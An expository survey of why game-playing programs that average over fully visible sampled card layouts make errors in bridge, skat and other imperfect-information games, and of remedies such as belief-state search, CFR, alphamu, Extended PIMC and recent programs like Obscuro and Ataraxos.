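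Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, tested search in gin rummy against a fixed set of expert rules. A search that redealt the hidden cards before each simulation won 10% of games with 10 simulations per move and 26% with 120. With the hidden cards visible, the same search won 41% and 85%. They attribute the weak results to strategy fusion, but the evidence is indirect. Revealing the cards removes ordinary uncertainty as well as strategy fusion, as they acknowledge. Their search also wasn't plain averaging, because it combined its results in a single tree organized by what the player knows. The expert rules also ignore the opponent's hidden cards, yet they won most of their games against the search that redealt them.

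In bridge, the error still loses points for top programs. *19th World Computer-Bridge Championship*, a report on the 2015 event, describes a deal from the final in which the program WBridge5 had to take 12 of the 13 tricks. The dummy held the king, 9 and 3 of clubs, and leading the queen from declarer's hand would have avoided losing a club trick however the missing cards lay. But WBridge5 led a low club. Every card was visible in its sampled deals, so it could always choose correctly between the king and the 9 on the next play, and both leads scored the same. In the actual game the missing cards were hidden, and WBridge5 played the king and failed by one trick.

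The mistake lost WBridge5 14 IMPs, the units in which bridge teams compare their results on a deal. By Ginsberg's estimate, an expert gains about 1.5 IMPs per deal over an average club player, so this one card lost as much as an expert would gain in more than nine deals. WBridge5 lost the final by 17 IMPs. It had a method that avoids this error, but in such contracts it used the method only from the third trick, one trick too late. WBridge5 remains a standard opponent in research, for example in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026).

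A program can also lose a contract by neglecting what other players' actions reveal. *How Robots Play*, an undated article on bridge programs, describes a deal in which a defender led a spade at the second trick, which strongly suggested that the defender had no other spades. WBridge5 still put the chance of this holding at its original value of about 1.3%. It played a second round of spades, the defender trumped, and the contract failed.

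The website Bridge Base Online (BBO) has used GIB since 2005. In *Finally revealed*, a post on the site's forum, smerriman (2022) examined the calculations of a 2012 version and found that it still relied on plain averaging. Only the advanced version also had a separate planner for declarer. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* reports how these robots scored on deals that people had also played. In an event that tested only declarer's play, where 50% is an average score, the basic version scored 59% and ranked 135th among 633 players.

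Such a program can also blunder because of errors in its solver rather than clairvoyance. In one deal that smerriman investigated, GIB did not play a winning ace at the tenth trick, although waiting could not gain in any possible layout. The solver had returned a wrong result for 52 of the 100 sampled deals, so GIB was correctly averaging faulty results.

In December 2025, BBO replaced GIB with an upgraded program, GIBBO. According to BBO (2025), analysis with all the cards visible still plays a major role in its decisions, but neural networks now choose the opening lead and simulate play by players who can't see the hidden cards. When several cards are equally good in the older analysis, GIBBO picks the one a sensible human would play. In an interview published by BBO (2026), its developer, Lorand Dali, said that the old program assumed perfect play from its opponents, so its choice of card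 often appeared not to matter, and it then played something strange.

Skat programs have moved in the same direction. *Imperfect-Information Games on Quantum Computers* (2024) describes how they began with random sampling and a solver for visible cards, and later added weighted sampling and "paranoia search", which looks for a line of play that wins however the hidden cards lie. The engine in *Inner-Learning* (2026) uses rules about what each play implies to discard unlikely layouts, with almost no loss of speed. But *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games* (2025) still judges a skat program mainly by how often its results match those of a solver that sees every card. This measure counts a soloist's win as an error if the game would have been lost with all cards visible and the soloist won it by making an opponent guess wrong.

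## Searching over what the player knows: remedies and their results

Averaging over clairvoyance sends the traveller down Road B because it solves each layout of the fork separately. A program can avoid the mistake by searching over belief states instead, and choosing a single action for each belief state. The search goes as follows:

1. Start from the visible position and a belief state *b*, which gives every possible world *w* a probability *b*(*w*).
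2. Try an action *a* and list what the player might observe as a result. The probability of observation *o* is *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*), the sum over all worlds of *b*(*w*) × *P*(*o* | *w*, *a*).
3. For each observation, update the belief state by Bayes' rule. The new probability of *w* is *b*(*w*) × *P*(*o* | *w*, *a*) / *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*), so worlds that made the observation likely gain weight and worlds that ruled it out disappear.
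4. Search onward from each new belief state *b*′ in the same way, until the game ends.
5. Average the results over the observations, and keep the action with the best average.

If *R*(*b*, *a*) is the average payoff that the action brings immediately, the value of a belief state is

> *V*(*b*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*b*, *a*) + sum over *o* of *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) × *V*(*b*′)]

Here the program averages over worlds, then picks the best action. Averaging over clairvoyance reverses that order for every move after the first.

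At an unmarked fork, left and right are each worth −49, so the search takes Road A. It also values the bench correctly. Sitting there reveals nothing and leaves the belief state unchanged, so the bench can't be worth more than the best other option.

### A sign that may be wrong

Suppose that a free sign at the fork points to the bigger heap with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half. Before reading it, the traveller considers both layouts equally likely. Afterwards, by Bayes' rule, the branch it points to has the heap with probability 0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)), which is simply *p*. Following the sign is therefore worth

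> 2*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 102*p* − 100

This exceeds Road A's value of 1 only if *p* is greater than 101/102, or about 99.02%. If the sign is right 99 times out of 100, Road B is worth 0.98, so the traveller should still take Road A. Such a sign is worth nothing because it would not change the decision.

The search also accounts for when information arrives. If two independent signs, each right 95% of the time, stand where the roads divide, the traveller can take Road B when they agree and Road A when they don't, which is worth 1.65 on average. If both signs stand at the later fork on Road B, the traveller has already given up Road A before seeing whether they agree. Road B is then worth −3.10 on average, and the signs are useless.

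### Cost, and opponents who think

A game with many possible observations has far too many belief states to search. Ginsberg's exact method for bridge finds optimal plans for endings of up to about 32 cards, compared with 16 for an earlier method by Frank and colleagues. But Cazenave and Ventos report that each additional card multiplied the running time by about 100. At that rate, if a 32-card ending took one minute, a full 52-card deal would take 10⁴⁰ minutes.

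An opponent adds a second difficulty, because *P*(*o* | *w*, *a*) is no longer a known number, as it was for the sign. When the observation is an opponent's bet, it is the probability that they would bet with a particular hidden card. That depends on their strategy, and a good strategy depends on how the player will respond.

The three-card poker game shows the circle. Suppose the second player holds the 2 and the first player bets. Let *q* be the probability that the bettor has the 3. Matching the bet is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 2 − 4*q*, and passing is worth −1, so the second player should match if *q* is below 3/4. If the first player never bluffs with the 1, *q* is 1 and the second player should always pass, but then bluffing becomes profitable. If the first player always bluffs, *q* falls to 1/2 and the second player should always match, which makes bluffing a mistake again. The circle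 ends only when the first player bluffs once for every three bets with the 3 and the second player matches with the 2 a third of the time, because neither can then gain by changing strategy.

Equilibrium methods look for such a pair of strategies directly. The best known is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays a game against itself many times. At each information set, it records how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, a quantity called regret, and shifts probability toward the actions with positive regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies over time approaches an equilibrium. CFR avoids strategy fusion because it stores one set of probabilities per information set. It can also learn to bluff because the simulated opponent doesn't see the hidden cards.

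### Achievable sets and αµ

To correct declarer's play in GIB, Ginsberg had the program track achievable sets, which are sets of deals where a single plan wins in every deal. With the missing queen, the deals where West has it form an achievable set, and so do the deals where East has it, but the two sets combined do not. GIB can therefore distinguish a line that only postpones the guess from one that works wherever the queen is.

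The exact version of this idea works only up to about 32 cards. For full deals, Ginsberg used an approximation called squeaky wheel optimization, which builds a solution quickly, finds the parts that turned out badly, gives them priority and builds again.

The new method reportedly raised GIB's score on the Bridge Master problems from 100 to 163 out of 180, but gained only about 0.1 IMPs per ordinary deal. The two figures are compatible because the problems are chosen so that bad planning fails, and most deals are not. A gain of 0.1 IMPs is a fifth of Ginsberg's estimate of the margin between ordinary experts and the strongest players in the world. It is also hard to detect, because he puts the standard deviation of the result on one deal at about 5.5 IMPs. An advantage of 0.1 would need about 12,000 deals to reach twice its standard error.

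The αµ algorithm of Cazenave and Ventos postpones clairvoyance by a chosen number of declarer's moves, *M*. Up to that point, declarer must play the same card in every world still possible. Then a double-dummy solver works out who wins in each world. With *M* = 1, this is plain averaging.

To deal with non-locality, αµ also delays choosing between declarer's options. For each position it stores a list of outcome vectors, such as [1 0 0] for a win in only the first of three worlds. It discards a vector only if another is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. In the three-world tree described earlier, Max can get [1 0 0] or [0 1 1] at *d*, and αµ keeps both. Min can choose between *d* and *e* separately in each world, so αµ combines each vector with the [1 0 0] from *e* by taking the lower result in each world. That gives [1 0 0] and [0 0 0] at *b*. αµ discards the second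 and correctly chooses *b* over *c*.

Searching further can only lower a move's score, because a world that is lost even to a clairvoyant declarer can't become a win. So the search can stop if the best score is the same after searching one move deeper, since no other move can beat it. Even with such shortcuts, αµ with *M* = 3 took 10 to 20 times as long per move as plain averaging.

Cazenave and Ventos compared the two methods as declarer on the same random deals, in 3NT (at least nine tricks without trumps) and 7NT (all 13). The last column is αµ's margin of wins over losses on the deals where the two methods got different results, multiplied by the share of all deals where this happened.

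| Contract | *M* | Sampled worlds | Deals with different results | Of these, won by αµ | Net gain over all deals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3NT | 3 | 20 | 10.6% | 58.0% | 1.7 |
| 7NT | 2 | 20 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.8 |
| 7NT | 3 | 20 | 3.3% | 67.3% | 1.2 |
| 7NT | 4 | 20 | 3.7% | 67.9% | 1.3 |
| 7NT | 2 | 40 | 3.2% | 63.0% | 0.8 |
| 7NT | 3 | 40 | 3.5% | 63.7% | 1.0 |
| 7NT | 4 | 40 | 3.7% | 65.5% | 1.1 |

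So αµ made the contract on about one more deal in every hundred. The 3NT figure is the least certain because it is based on 200 deals with different results and has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

αµ can miss uncommon dangers because its samples are small. A danger present in 5% of layouts will be missing from a sample of 20 more than a third of the time. So far, αµ has also been a method only for declarer, and it assumes that the defenders see every card. It would therefore still treat as lost the skat ending in which the soloist can win only if an opponent guesses wrong.

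### Extended PIMC

Arjonilla and colleagues postpone the assumption of clairvoyance for both players. Their Extended PIMC samples worlds, plays random moves in them down to a depth *d*, and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. From these trials it builds a small game that records what each player would have observed. It then solves this game with a method that chooses one strategy per information set, such as CFR or information set search, which applies a minimax rule to information sets instead of single positions. At a depth of 1, Extended PIMC is again plain averaging.

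The rock-paper-scissors variant shows how the remedy helps in games with an opponent. At depth 2, the small game being solved includes the second player's reply, which can't depend on the first player's hidden choice. An equilibrium solver values staying at 0, so the first player no longer gives up 0.6 to leave.

The researchers tested Extended PIMC in matches of 500 games against plain averaging with one second per move. In dark chess, where players see an opposing piece only if they could capture it, Extended PIMC with 100 seconds per move won 45% of games at depth 1, 65% at depth 2 and 80% at depth 3. Depth 1 is plain averaging, so plain averaging gained nothing from having 100 times as much time per move as its opponent. With 1,000 seconds per move, depth 3 won nearly every game.

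Greater depth did not improve results in a two-player card game or in Battleship, as Arjonilla and colleagues expected, because both players see most of what happens in these games. Reducing strategy fusion does not always help when observations are private, either. In dark chess, depth 2 did worse than depth 1 against a different opponent.

These tests are weaker evidence about clairvoyance than they look. The chess board was only 4×4, and Extended PIMC had far more time than its opponent. More importantly, it evaluated positions with random playouts instead of solving them. Random players aren't clairvoyant, because they don't tailor their moves to the hidden facts, so part of the gain may come from ordinary lookahead. The researchers also tried exact minimax evaluation on smaller boards, where it raised the success rate from about 50% to nearly 70% in 3×3 dark hex, a connection game with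 hidden stones, but lowered it in a hidden version of tic-tac-toe.

### Sampling without clairvoyance

Information set Monte Carlo tree search also samples worlds, but it searches them in one shared tree instead of solving each separately. Each simulation draws a new world, and positions that look the same to the player about to move share one record of each action's results. At the fork, "left" scores 2 in about half the simulations and −100 in the rest, so its average settles near −49. The same samples could have led plain averaging to recommend Road B. Sampling does no harm here because the traveller's choice depends only on what the traveller can see.

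Researchers still use this method as a general-purpose starting point. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, language models wrote new search rules within this framework, along with the code that samples hidden facts for each game. Automatic checks rejected any sampler that read the opponent's real hidden state.

The method spends most of its simulations on moves that have done well so far, and Arjonilla and colleagues argue that misleading early estimates can misdirect the search. Their depth-3 program outperformed it in all three games with private observations. Standard tree search also doesn't find the mixture of bluffs and honest bets that poker requires.

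### The strongest recent programs

In fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. The number of possible positions a player has to consider can grow from a few hundred to millions within a few moves. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Obscuro keeps the full list of possible positions in memory and samples up to a few hundred of them each turn. From these it builds a small game with hidden information, computes an approximate equilibrium using a form of CFR, extends the promising lines and repeats until time runs out.

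A full analysis would also have to include positions that matter only because of what one player thinks the other thinks, and so on. There can be 10¹⁸ of these. Obscuro leaves out positions once it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled them out. This shortcut has no theoretical guarantee, but it still allows bluffing.

Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against other people. Yet it is still clairvoyant at the edge of its search, where it takes its values from Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine that is given the whole board. Zhang and Sandholm also built a version that only counts material and visible squares. The full program scored 82% against it, so the clairvoyant values were much better than crude ones that don't use hidden information. But even the crude version scored 55% against the previous best program, which shows how much the search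 itself contributes.

In Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, too many for any program to list. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned by playing against itself. One of its neural networks learned to choose moves and predict results, and another learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has seen.

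Before each move, Ataraxos samples arrangements from the second network, tries its candidate moves in them and averages the results. GIB did something similar in 1998, but in Ataraxos's simulations the first network plays both sides, using only what each side could see. No solver sees the hidden pieces. Ataraxos then uses the averages to adjust the probabilities of its moves and picks one at random, which keeps it hard to predict.

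Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost only a few thousand dollars. The same approach set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. Plain averaging would assign no value to hints. Ataraxos assumes that its opponents play as it does, both when it guesses their pieces and when it simulates their moves, so its guesses could be less accurate against an unusual opponent.

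Learning through self-play has also worked in a faster game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as feedback. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Its training didn't involve solving visible versions of the game, so it couldn't introduce clairvoyance.

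Progress in bridge has been slower. In 2022 a program called Nook, from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions. Fortune (2022) pointed out that Nook and the champions played separately against other computer programs, not against each other. Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, describes Nook's method as probabilistic inductive logic programming, in which a system learns rules that people can read.

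In December 2025, *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games* still listed averaging over clairvoyance among the state-of-the-art methods and described the best bridge and skat programs as mainly search-based. GIBBO, GIB's successor on Bridge Base Online, still relies partly on double-dummy analysis.
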